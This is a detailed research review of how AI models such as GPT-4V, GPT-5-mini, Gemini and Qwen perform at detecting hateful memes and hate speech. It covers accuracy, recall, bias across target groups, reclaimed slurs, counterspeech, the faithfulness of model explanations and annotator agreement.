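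Asking GPT-4V to reason step by step barely helped. It gained 0.2 points on hatefulness, or four memes out of 2,000. Several open models got worse, and Qwen-VL's overall macro-F1 fell from 59.0% to 54.0%. Sun and colleagues' video system, described in the previous section, gained somewhat more from written reasoning, but it also used a newer model.

Lin and colleagues also put labelled examples into LLaVA's prompt, and its overall accuracy fell from 65.8% with no examples to 57.5% with five and 44.5% with six. On the hatefulness task, its scores with three examples were nearly the same as those of a detector that flags nothing, while its accuracy with six, 40.6%, was close to that of one that flags everything. Misogyny detection was the exception, improving from 57.1% to 69.1% with five examples. The researchers suspect that LLaVA saw too few prompts with several images during training.

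That weakness is specific to one model and one way of choosing examples. Lin and colleagues picked their examples at random and used the same ones for every meme. Van and Wu gave Gemini Pro Vision labelled memes that resembled the one under review, half of them hateful and half harmless. Its accuracy on the 1,000 test memes rose from 66.1% without examples to 71.8% with four and 72.9% with eight. Chowdhury and colleagues measured a smaller benefit for GPT-4o mini. Its recall rose from 51% to 57%, but the share of harmless memes it flagged also rose, from 23% to 26%.

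### GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini

GPT-4o was about five points more accurate than GPT-4V. In Van and Wu's tests, it scored 75.5% on the 1,000 test memes, compared with 70.3% for GPT-4V, and 76.9% on the second test set of 2,000 memes. The second set appears to be the one Lin and colleagues used for their hatefulness task, where GPT-4V scored 71.7%. Some of the gain may come from the prompt, because Van and Wu included a full definition of hate and the earlier tests included none. In *Detecting and Correcting Hate Speech in Multimodal Memes*, Van and Wu had given an open LLaVA model the same kind of definition, and it scored only 63.0% on the first set. On the second it scored 62.2%, slightly below the accuracy of flagging nothing.

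The newest OpenAI model with a published zero-shot score on these memes appears to be GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5 from 2025. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the video system, report an accuracy of 75.8% and a recall of 66.3%. They also tested a debate procedure called ARCADE, in which a "prosecutor" looks for hidden hate, a "defender" looks for innocent readings, and GPT-5-mini decides as the "judge". The table converts the published rates into numbers of memes, with the estimates derived above for GPT-4V.

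| Detector | Hateful memes caught (of 490) | Harmless memes flagged (of 510) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | about 227 (46%) | about 34 (7%) | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 325 (66%) | 77 (15%) | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-mini with ARCADE | 403 (82%) | 142 (28%) | 77.1% |

GPT-5-mini caught nearly 100 more hateful memes than GPT-4V but wrongly flagged 43 more harmless ones, so it is a better detector that also flags memes more readily. The debate mostly strengthened this tendency to flag. It caught another 78 hateful memes but added 65 false alarms, for a net gain of 13 correct classifications in 1,000 memes. A platform that wants higher recall might be happy with this trade, even though accuracy barely improves.

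Accuracy also obscures a large difference in the errors GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini make. Sun and colleagues ran both on the dataset's 500 development memes, a separate set for tuning detectors, and GPT-4o scored 73.8% and GPT-5-mini 73.0%. Their recall and F1 scores imply that GPT-4o caught 194 of 250 hateful memes and flagged 75 of 250 harmless ones, while GPT-5-mini caught 145 and flagged about 30. On these memes, a platform that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini with the same prompt would have removed about 45 fewer harmless memes and left up 49 more hateful ones.

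On a test set of 1,000 memes, chance alone can move an accuracy of 75% by nearly three points in either direction, so the difference between GPT-4o's 75.5% and GPT-5-mini's 75.8% doesn't show that either model is more accurate. GPT-5-mini's recall was 58% on the development memes and 66% on the test memes, although the same researchers measured both, using memes from the same collection.

### Fine-tuned models and people

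Models with training on the dataset still do better. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, compared many of them, and the best had accuracies of 80–81%. Their own experiments started from two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The results for the smaller one show what labelled data adds to one particular model:

| Detector | Learned from labelled Hateful Memes? | Accuracy |
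|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No | 63.1% |
| The same model, trained to explain and then judge | Yes | 67.0% |
| The same model, trained to answer yes or no | Yes | 72.2% |
| The same model, trained with ProKDA | Yes | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | No | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 75.8% |
| Human annotators | Trained on the guidelines | 84.7% |

ProKDA trains a model in three stages. Software first looks up background for each training meme on Wikipedia, and the model learns to use it to explain the meme. The model then learns to answer yes or no on whether a meme is hateful, and finally practises on the memes it was least sure about. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat GPT-4o by nearly five points. Ordinary fine-tuning fell short of that result, reaching only 72.2%. The highest score in the comparison, 81.2% for MemeReason, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, may come from a test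 set with a different share of hateful memes, so the ranking at the top is uncertain.

Surprisingly, training the model to explain its verdict first made it worse than training it to answer directly. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found this in *ExPO-HM*. They attribute it to explanations that name the wrong target or the wrong rule and then lead the model to the wrong verdict. Rewarding the model only for correct yes-or-no answers did not fix this, because the reward carries too little information about what was wrong with the explanation. It worked better to teach the model a detailed policy manual first, with the types of attack and the protected groups, and the yes-or-no question later.

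The gap is wider when a detector has to rank memes. A fine-tuned system in *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had an AUROC of 87.0%, against 74.2% for GPT-4o in Van and Wu's test. On the competition's second test set, GPT-4o's accuracy of 76.9% was about level with the 76.5% of the most accurate winning team, but its AUROC was 76.3%, against 84.5% for the winning team with the highest AUROC. A platform would therefore lose little by using GPT-4o in place of the 2020 winners if it only needs a verdict on each meme, but it would lose more if it wants to send the most suspicious memes to reviewers first.

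Humans still score about nine points higher than GPT-5-mini on this dataset and four points higher than the best fine-tuned models. Part of the gap to the zero-shot models may come from how little information they have about the labeling guidelines, rather than from a failure to understand memes. The human annotators had hours of training on those guidelines, and fine-tuned models learn from thousands of labels that follow them. A zero-shot model gets at most a one-paragraph definition, with no examples of how the annotators resolved borderline cases.

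### Whether the models had already seen the memes

Hateful Memes has been public since 2020. The full dataset has 12,000 memes, including those added for the competition (*Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, 2025). Developers train multimodal models on huge collections of web data and rarely publish the contents, so the training data may include the memes, possibly with their labels. Such overlap, known as data contamination, inflates test scores (*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, 2025).

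The effect of data contamination depends on what the training data included. If it included the labels of the test memes, the model's score partly measures memorization. If it included only the labels of the training memes, the model has learned from some of the same labelled examples as the fine-tuned models, so "zero-shot" is the wrong name for the result. Training on the memes without labels would probably help least. The originals had circulated in public Facebook groups anyway, so a model could have learned many of the jokes without training on the dataset.

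In all of these cases, the published accuracy would be higher than the model's accuracy on new memes of the same difficulty, and the real gap between it and the fine-tuned models might be larger than it looks. Most of the recent fine-tuned models start from multimodal models that could also have been trained on the test memes, so they are not a clean comparison either. Comparisons over time are also less reliable, because GPT-5-mini's developers had about two more years than GPT-4V's to pick up copies of the dataset.

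There is little direct evidence on whether this happened. The 2023 GPT-4V study mentions the model's "propensity for memorization" as a reason to rely mainly on worked examples instead of scores, but does not tie the problem to Hateful Memes. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) systematically checks 12 multimodal models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its five datasets, two of them recent enough to serve as a contrast with the older ones, do not include Hateful Memes.

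GPT-5-mini got 242 of the 1,000 test memes wrong, so it is unlikely to have memorized all the labels, but it could still have remembered some. Testing models on newer or less familiar collections avoids part of this problem, and the results for more recent models also come from such collections.

### Newer models on other memes

*MemeLogos* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on MemeMind, a collection of harmful and harmless memes in which "harmful" includes vulgarity and jokes about sexual consent as well as hate. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 77.9%, a precision of 87.0% and a recall of 57.4%, which gives a false positive rate of about 6.5% by the same calculation as for GPT-4V. Qwen3.6-plus, a recent Chinese model, flagged even fewer memes, with a precision of 92.3% and a recall of 51.0%. Like GPT-4V in 2023, both models were usually right when they flagged a meme but missed around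 half of the harmful ones. *AHA-Memes* (2026) also reports low recall for zero-shot models on Arabic memes, while the best fine-tuned models caught about two-thirds of the hateful ones.

On MemeMind, GPT-5.5 scored lower than CLIP, a much smaller model from 2021 that matches pictures with text. CLIP reached 80.8% after training on the collection. However, it reached 80.3% from the pictures alone, which means that harmful memes in MemeMind often look different from harmless ones. A model can learn those differences from labelled examples without understanding the joke, but a model that hasn't been trained on such examples can't use them. On Hateful Memes, the benign confounders largely prevent models from relying on visual differences.

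Gu and colleagues also show that a model can benefit from labelled data through its prompt, without fine-tuning. They distilled 2,541 rules from the labelled training memes. Before each verdict, their system looked up relevant rules, some pointing to "harmful" and some to "harmless". This raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, from 73.2% to 87.0%. The same rules raised its accuracy from 64.7% to 77.5% on PrideMM, a collection of memes about LGBTQ+ people from which the system had seen no examples. The best model trained on PrideMM itself scored 78.1%. At least some of what a model gains from labelled data therefore carries over from one collection to another.

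The choice of model matters as much as its age. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) compares four models on 354 memes about COVID-19:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 58.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 52.0% |

Claude's lead is larger by AUROC than by accuracy. By AUROC, Claude was 28 points better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini were only 8 to 11 points better. Accuracy is typically far above AUROC when a collection has more harmless than harmful memes and the model labels most of both kinds harmless. With 354 memes, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the result covers only one subject and one prompt.

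Sun and colleagues' own collection, H-VLI, produces a different order. It consists of 5,569 pairs of a picture and a text, and annotators judged the combination after seeing suggested labels for each half. The "hard" pairs are those in which two harmless halves make a hateful whole, or two hateful-looking halves make a harmless one. These are the results for the yes-or-no question on the 1,178 test pairs, 39% of them hateful:

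| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 94.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.6% | 77.9% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 | 74.3% | 68.3% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.9% | 93.1% | 78.1% |

The two Gemini models did best and clearly beat the trained systems, the best of which scored 72.7%, though those systems used much older technology. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage, because it was one of the two models used to write captions for the difficult pairs. Zero-shot models don't always have low recall. GPT-4o caught 94% of the hateful pairs here, but false alarms lowered its accuracy, mostly on pairs where the picture or the text looks hateful but the other half makes it harmless.

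GPT-5's accuracy on the hard pairs is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, but this seems to be partly due to how the question was asked. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5 to choose between five kinds of hate and "not hateful", it chose correctly for 80.5% of all pairs and 69.2% of the hard ones. A correct category implies a correct yes-or-no label, so a platform could have converted these answers into yes-or-no labels and got at least 80.5% of them right, compared with 74.3% when GPT-5 was asked directly whether each pair was hateful. GPT-5-mini also did better with categories, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse.

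### Plain text

Hate is easier to detect in text without pictures, at least when the words themselves are hateful. The most direct evidence comes from *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), which re-ran HateBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests hate detectors on text written by language models. HateBench's creators asked six models for hateful, neutral and positive texts about 34 identity groups, sometimes with prompts designed to bypass the models' safeguards, and labelled the results by hand. Becker, Jongen and colleagues wanted to extend the benchmark but could not label thousands of new texts themselves, so they used GPT-5-mini, after checking its labels against the human ones on the original texts.

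GPT-5-mini's labels agreed with the human yes-or-no labels for 86.6% of these texts, with 91.8% recall and 81.7% precision. Most of its mistakes were false alarms. It flagged 748 of the texts that people had labelled harmless (about 18%) and passed 270 that people had labelled hateful. On Hateful Memes, the same model flagged a similar share of the harmless items, 15%, but caught only 66% of the hateful ones. The two tests used different prompts and material, so they are not strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the model's main difficulty with memes is recognizing hate that is not stated outright.

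On this text, zero-shot GPT-5-mini also does as well as a detector trained for the task. TweetHate, the best dedicated detector in the original benchmark, had the same accuracy (86.6%) and almost the same F1 (0.864, against 0.865 for GPT-5-mini). When Becker and colleagues ran the dedicated detectors again, TweetHate scored 0.844 and OpenAI's current moderation service scored 0.838.

Results varied widely around these averages. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the human labels on only about 6% of the texts by GPT-3.5, but on 29% of those by OPT, an older open model from Meta whose output often rambles. Its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians, while its lowest scores included 0.75 for texts about Asian people, 0.76 for Black people and 0.77 for non-binary people. F1 depends partly on what share of a group's texts are hateful, so these figures alone do not prove that the model judges texts about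 some groups less accurately.

Becker and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini label the new texts and used its labels to score the dedicated detectors. OpenAI's moderation service came first on every measure. The researchers suspect this is because OpenAI also made GPT-5-mini. If so, the ranking partly shows which detector agrees most with GPT-5-mini.

A more serious limit is that machines wrote all these texts, many in response to a direct request for something hateful about a named group. The dedicated detectors did worse on a collection of comments written by people, where F1 fell to 0.66 for TweetHate, 0.52 for OpenAI's moderation service, and 0.48 for Google's Perspective. Becker and colleagues did not run GPT-5-mini on those comments, but they cite earlier work in which prompted language models often did worse than fine-tuned ones on real-world text in several languages. The 86.6% is therefore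 a good estimate for explicit, machine-written hate in English, but probably too high for what people post.

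## What the models miss, what they flag wrongly and the reasons they give

A model with 75% accuracy mislabels one meme in four, and reducing those errors requires knowing what caused them. To judge a meme, a model has to read its words and picture, recognize the people and symbols in it, know what it alludes to, combine the words with the picture and work out what the author meant. A failure at any of these steps can produce the same wrong label, so the label alone doesn't show which step failed.

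### Where the judgement fails

Some memes are hard to read. After comparing prompts, Rizwan and colleagues examined the 799 memes that the larger LLaVA-1.5 had misjudged with its best prompt. They divided each picture into 5 to 12 regions, covered one region at a time with a white patch and ran the model again. Many of the hateful memes it had missed had tiny lettering or cluttered pictures, and covering some of the clutter often led to the right answer. This suggests that the clutter had caused the errors, but the evidence is weakened because the researchers used a setting that makes the model's answers partly random, and up to 12 attempts per meme gave it many chances to get the right answer by luck.

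Recognition can fail even when the model has the necessary knowledge. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury and colleagues asked four models for a verdict and a short justification on 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. One meme joked about the Holocaust over a photograph of Nazi soldiers. With no examples in the prompt, LLaVA-7B identified the soldiers and called the meme hateful. With three labelled examples, it described only "people, possibly from a past era" and called the meme harmless. (The paper's text gives the two verdicts in the opposite order, but the printed answers and the researchers' explanation fit the order given here.) Recognition can also be incomplete, as when GPT-4V identified the Templar Cross only as a medieval emblem.

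Other memes depend on knowledge that the picture doesn't supply. One of Chowdhury and colleagues' examples mocks a child with cancer, and all the models classified it as harmless. LLaVA interpreted it as a joke about the man in the photograph. Rizwan and colleagues found the same weakness with memes that put words like "sandwich maker" next to pictures of cheerful women. Covering parts of these memes did not help, which would make sense if the model was missing the stereotype rather than a visual detail.

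A model can also interpret a meme's image and caption correctly but fail to combine them. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a photograph of a border patrol agent with a distressed immigrant family, captioned as a family trip in Mexico. Qwen2-7B correctly described the agent, the probable immigrants and the ironic caption, then reported that the meme contained nothing offensive.

Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, looked for this kind of failure more systematically by repeating the covering test on a Qwen3-VL model. They had trained the model to detect hateful memes, so their results may not carry over to zero-shot use. Of 50 hateful memes the model missed, it classified 27 correctly when the researchers covered part of the text, and also when they covered part of the picture instead. In these cases, the model was therefore using both the text and the picture but drawing the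 wrong conclusion from the combination. The person who reviewed the results rated 33 of the 50 as easy for a human, so most of the mistakes were not borderline cases.

The last step is judging intent. FBHM is a collection of 5,000 memes that Bhaskar and colleagues built to separate the type of joke from its target. They made 500 basic memes covering 25 ways of expressing or opposing hate, then produced ten versions of each that differ only in the group named. The largest cluster of hateful memes that GPT-5-mini missed consisted of 44 sarcastic memes that sounded supportive of the group. Because every joke appears in ten versions, those 44 memes may come from as few as five jokes. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that disguising content lowers detection.

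### Two GPT-4V errors from GOAT-Bench

Lin and colleagues print two of GPT-4V's errors on hateful memes, with the model's explanations. The first meme shows Adolf Hitler working on some papers, with the caption "mmm...this gas bill is getting expensive". It turns the gas chambers into a joke about household costs. GPT-4V classified it as harmless. According to the model's explanation, the meme expresses a common complaint about the cost of living, and the humor comes from the contrast between a serious man and a trivial problem. The explanation mentioned a "historical or significant setting" but did not identify Hitler.

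Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V failed to connect "gas" with Hitler. That is plausible, but GPT-4V may instead have failed to recognize Hitler, or it may have recognized him but not used the information, since OpenAI had trained it to refuse to identify people in pictures. A platform could fix a recognition problem by adding the names of public figures to the prompt, but this would not help a model that recognizes Hitler and misses the allusion. Asking GPT-4V about the same meme with Hitler's name in the prompt would have helped distinguish these explanations.

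The second meme shows a man with a serious expression. According to GPT-4V's description, the text suggests that he expects the society of the country that let him in to change to suit his beliefs. GPT-4V called the meme hateful because it could promote the stereotype that immigrants make unreasonable demands, but the human label is "harmless". Lin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V was trained on a lot of hostile material about immigrants and Muslims, and so is quick to flag any content that involves them.

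This case is less clear-cut than the first. Immigration status is one of the protected characteristics in the dataset's own definition, and a reasonable person could share GPT-4V's reading. The label could also be wrong. When Rizwan and colleagues reviewed memes from the same dataset that were labeled harmless but that LLaVA had flagged, they thought many were hateful. The meme still shows that a model's output can differ from the human labels on whether a complaint about one immigrant is an attack on immigrants in general.

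GPT-4V misjudged about 566 of the 2,000 memes in this task, and Lin and colleagues picked these two as illustrations, so they don't show how common each type of error is. The second meme also doesn't establish a bias against a group. Testing for that would require comparing verdicts across groups, ideally using versions of the same meme that differ only in the group.

The explanations are also weak evidence of how GPT-4V reached its verdicts. Lin and colleagues obtained them through what they call abductive reasoning, which elsewhere in the paper means giving a model the label and asking for reasons that lead to it. If they did the same here, the explanations justify a label GPT-4V was given rather than describe how it reached a verdict.

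### Error rates by target group

Wang and Song (2026) made such a comparison for text in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They used HateCheck, a 2021 set of short English test sentences, in which 421 sentences exist in seven versions. The versions differ only in the group they name: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. In September 2026 they gave these versions to four current Chinese language models: Hy4 Preview, DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

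All four models did very well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless sentences passed) between 95% and 97%. But Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful sentences (9.2%) when they were about women, compared with an average of about 0.9% when the same sentences were about the other six groups. DeepSeek missed 4.9% of the sentences about women and about 0.5% of the others. GLM's gap was smaller, at 1.6 percentage points, and MiniMax missed only two of the sentences about women. Hy4 also missed somewhat more of the hateful sentences about immigrants.

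Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did little to narrow the gap for women, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap fell from 8.3 points to 6.7 and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, changes small enough that they could be due to chance. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 points to 6.7. Hy4 passed 13 sentences it had flagged without the definition, giving as its reason that immigrants were not on the list.

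Sending uncertain verdicts to human reviewers would not fix the gap either. Wang and Song found no systematic difference between groups in how confident the models were when they made mistakes, so this review would not single out the missed sentences about women.

According to Wang and Song, classifiers from 2021 already had about twice the error rate on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups. For Hy4 and DeepSeek the ratio is now around ten to one, partly because they make so few errors on the other groups. MiniMax has no clear gap, which suggests that the gap is avoidable. These results are all for short, artificial sentences without pictures, and Wang and Song tested no American models.

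Naming a group in an ordinary sentence no longer causes many false alarms in these four models. Older classifiers often learned to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse, because it appeared so often in abusive training examples. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but 8 of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, most of the differences between groups disappeared.

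Many dedicated detectors still flag harmless text because it names a group. Becker and colleagues found that Google's Perspective flagged 595 machine-written texts about gay people, of which 508 were harmless by the study's labels. One of the harmless texts was written in the voice of someone glad to be gay. Most of the other dedicated detectors had the same problem. Some multimodal models also make this mistake with memes, or at least did recently. Chowdhury and colleagues show a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish" that both LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku labelled hateful. LLaVA's explanation cited a derogatory statement that was not in the meme.

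Few studies measure errors by group. Iftikhar and Ayyasamy reviewed 56 studies of hate speech detection from 2017 to 2025 and found that only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, according to Vergani's *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026). Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

Most of the evidence on dialect is old. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2019 that found that classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more often than other tweets, in one case up to twice as often. The classifiers had learned this from human labels. When researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive.

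In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used fine-tuned classifier. Its toxicity scores were on average 1.8 times as high for African American English as for Standard American English, and its "identity hate" scores were 8.8 times as high. A higher score changes a verdict only if it crosses the flagging threshold, so even a large ratio may lead to few extra wrongly flagged posts if most scores in both dialects are far below it. There appear to be no comparable figures for current multimodal models, so it is unclear whether they share this bias.

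There is better evidence on reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group have taken over to express pride or friendship. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs, one against Black people, one against gay people and one against women. They asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge how each post used the slur.

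Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, then gave the posts to four general language models, including GPT-4o, and four systems built for moderation. Each either classified the slur as reclaimed or derogatory, or gave an output that the researchers could convert into that choice. Cohen's kappa for agreement with the annotators' majority view ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was highest for the slur against women. For the slur against Black people, only one system scored above 0, at 0.04.

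About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than that, and only with a longer prompt that defined both uses. The moderation system WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, although its developers built it to check chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

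These results are poor, but the annotators barely agreed with one another either. Chance and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and only 0.06 for the one against Black people. No system can agree closely with a majority view that the annotators hardly share. The systems did worst on the slur that the annotators agreed on least, so part of the apparent bias against Black users may come from the labels.

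The annotators and the models may also have answered slightly different questions. The annotators assumed that the author of each post belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. The same words can be friendly from a member of the group and hateful from anyone else. In Chance and colleagues' study, Perspective's scores for two of the three slurs were closer to the annotators' answers when the annotators imagined an outsider as the author. A platform that judges posts without knowing who wrote them is likely to make the same mistake, which would harm people who use reclaimed words.

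Changing the policy can reduce these false alarms, but it can also make it easier for real abuse to get through. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, stating that reclaimed language is allowed. Its F1 for recognizing reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, the probability of a violation that it assigned fell by an average of 13 points for reclaimed uses and 6 for derogatory ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from greater leniency toward both kinds of post.

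### Posts that oppose hate

Counterspeech, which answers or opposes hate, often quotes the words it objects to, so a detector that reacts to those words will flag it. Wang and Song's version of HateCheck includes 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, and MiniMax flagged 27 of them, or 16%. In its explanations, MiniMax often identified the abuse as a quotation but still classed it as hateful. The errors were spread evenly across the groups. MiniMax was also the model with no clear gap for women, so a model can treat groups equally and still be unreliable on counterspeech.

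Memes appear to be much harder. On the 4,500 test memes in FBHM, GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 58.4% and a macro-F1 of 50.2%. Two-thirds of these memes are hateful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 66.7%. The published figures are enough to work out the two error rates:

| FBHM test memes | Total | Flagged by GPT-5-mini (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 3,000 | about 2,220 (74%) |
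| Harmless | 1,500 | about 1,100 (73%) |

GPT-5-mini therefore flagged harmless memes in FBHM almost exactly as often as hateful ones, so its verdicts on that collection are nearly useless. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the same model flagged only 15% of the harmless memes in the Hateful Memes test set. The prompts differed, but the gap is probably due mainly to the memes themselves. The harmless memes in FBHM name a protected group, and many use words like "hate" or ironic praise without hostility toward that group.

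According to Bhaskar and colleagues, all the models whose errors they examined persistently flagged counterspeech as hateful, because hate-related words next to the name of a group influenced them more than the message did. Even with 32 labelled examples in the prompt, Qwen3-VL wrongly flagged about 75% of the harmless contrast memes and counterspeech. GPT-5-mini's largest cluster of false alarms consisted of 39 harmless memes with irregular lettering. The researchers think the models could make out the name of the group in these memes but not the harmless words around it.

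Bhaskar and colleagues designed FBHM to be difficult, so the rate of false alarms on ordinary posts would probably be lower. People who campaign against hate could still be flagged more often than average, because their posts look like FBHM's harmless memes. Labelling errors don't seem to explain the false alarms. An evaluator reviewed 50 harmless memes that the trained Qwen3-VL had flagged and agreed with the "harmless" label for 49 of them.

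### Whether the stated reason explains the verdict

All of these models can give a reason for their verdict, but Chowdhury and colleagues show why it is risky to treat that reason as an account of how the model decided. They compared LLaVA-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, all small or older models, and read the justifications as well as the labels. GPT-4o mini correctly called a racist meme about Black children hateful. But its justification cited the words "white people", which belong to the neutral template of the joke, and did not mention the actual insult, a line about a shooting range. LLaVA correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but justified the verdict with a phrase that does not appear in it.

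An accuracy score counts a correct verdict as a success even if the justification is bad. A platform might still care about the justification, because a model that objects to "white people" in one meme could flag a harmless one for the same reason. Chowdhury and colleagues do not report how many correct verdicts came with a bad justification, so their results don't show how much of the models' accuracy was luck. They also asked the models to give the verdict first, which makes the justifications even weaker evidence of how the models decided.

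Lin and colleagues give a similar example from GPT-4V. The meme shows women lying prostrate and a gun labelled "respect", which implies that the women should be threatened into showing it. GPT-4V correctly called the meme misogynistic, but gave a sensible-sounding explanation that didn't mention the gun. According to that explanation, the person in the picture is turning away from "respect" and towards "women", so the meme treats respect for women as unimportant.

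Wang and Song's sentences, which are identical except for the group they name, allow a stricter test, because a reason that decided the verdict should apply to every version of a sentence. Hy4 passed "I really can't stand women like you" on the grounds that it expressed dislike of a specific individual and did not dehumanize anyone or call for violence. It flagged the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. "Like you" is just as individual in both versions, and neither is more violent, so the stated reason cannot be the rule Hy4 applied. Of the 30 hateful sentences about women that Hy4 missed, 22 showed this contrast with at least one other group. Wang and Song found these cases by searching the explanations for set phrases, a crude method, but one that treats all the groups alike.

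Changing the prompt can also change a model's reasons more than its verdicts. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, the models' explanations adopted the wording of those definitions, whichever verdict the model gave. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*. Some verdicts also changed. Most of Gemma 2's changes were corrections, while Llama 3 and WildChat generally made more new mistakes than corrections. An explanation that repeats the platform's policy is therefore poor evidence that the model followed it.

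Explanations still have some uses. If a model cites words that are not in the post, a reviewer can discard its reason and reassess the post. Comparing explanations across nearly identical posts, as Wang and Song did, can also reveal inconsistencies that an accuracy score doesn't show.

The effect of fluent but wrong explanations on the people who read them is less clear. A moderator in a hurry might well accept GPT-4V's calm, detailed but wrong explanation of the gas bill meme. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Chowdhury and colleagues tested this. Testing it would require moderators to judge the same posts with and without the model's explanation, including posts that the model got wrong. If moderators who saw the explanations made more mistakes on those posts, a platform would do better to show the explanation only after moderators had made their decision.

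## Whose definition of hate the model applies

A model's verdict may differ from the human label because the model made a mistake, because the label is wrong, or because the model and the annotators use different definitions of hate. Accuracy counts every disagreement as a model error, so a platform that relies on accuracy may replace a model that was right or keep one that follows the wrong rule.

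### How often people agree

The simplest measure of agreement between two annotators is the share of items to which they give the same label. This share can be high by luck alone if one of the labels is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect if both annotators had handed out their labels at random, each keeping their own proportion of "hateful" verdicts:

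kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label the same 100 posts and each calls 10 of them hateful. They agree on 5 hateful posts and 85 harmless ones, so their observed agreement is 90%. By chance, both would say "hateful" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the posts and "harmless" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, a total of 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each had called 50 posts hateful and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. The lower value reflects the first pair's agreement on only 5 of the 15 posts that either of them called hateful.

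In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful AI-generated images with human-like characters, the first two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the images, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.562. These figures imply that the rarer of the two labels made up only about 5% of all labels. The annotators disagreed mainly about ambiguous details, such as the choice of a colour, and rarely about explicit ones, such as a noose.

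Annotators' agreement on what is hateful varies a lot between datasets. Kappa was 0.68 for the Hateful Memes dataset and 0.91 for the Arabic memes in *AHA-Memes*, whose written scheme counts an insult as "not hateful" if it has no protected target. Agreement on the type of attack was lower in the Arabic dataset, at 0.75. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) had annotators sort tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators, was 0.50 overall. It averaged 0.67 across languages but 0.49 across samples from English-speaking countries. A third category gives annotators another boundary to disagree about, and Kiela and colleagues left out a separate "offensive" class partly because they thought it would make the boundary less clear. The material and the annotators also differ between these studies, so the kappas don't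 show which scheme is best.

### Who the annotators are

Training affects how people label, as the gap between the two experts and the trained non-expert in Herrmann and colleagues' study showed. The final label was the majority view of the three, so the non-expert decided it whenever the experts disagreed.

A majority label also doesn't show who disagreed with it. If ten people judged a post and only the two who belong to the group it mentions recognized an old insult, the dataset would label the post harmless, and a model that called it hateful would be marked wrong. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which majority labels systematically underrepresented the views of minority annotators.

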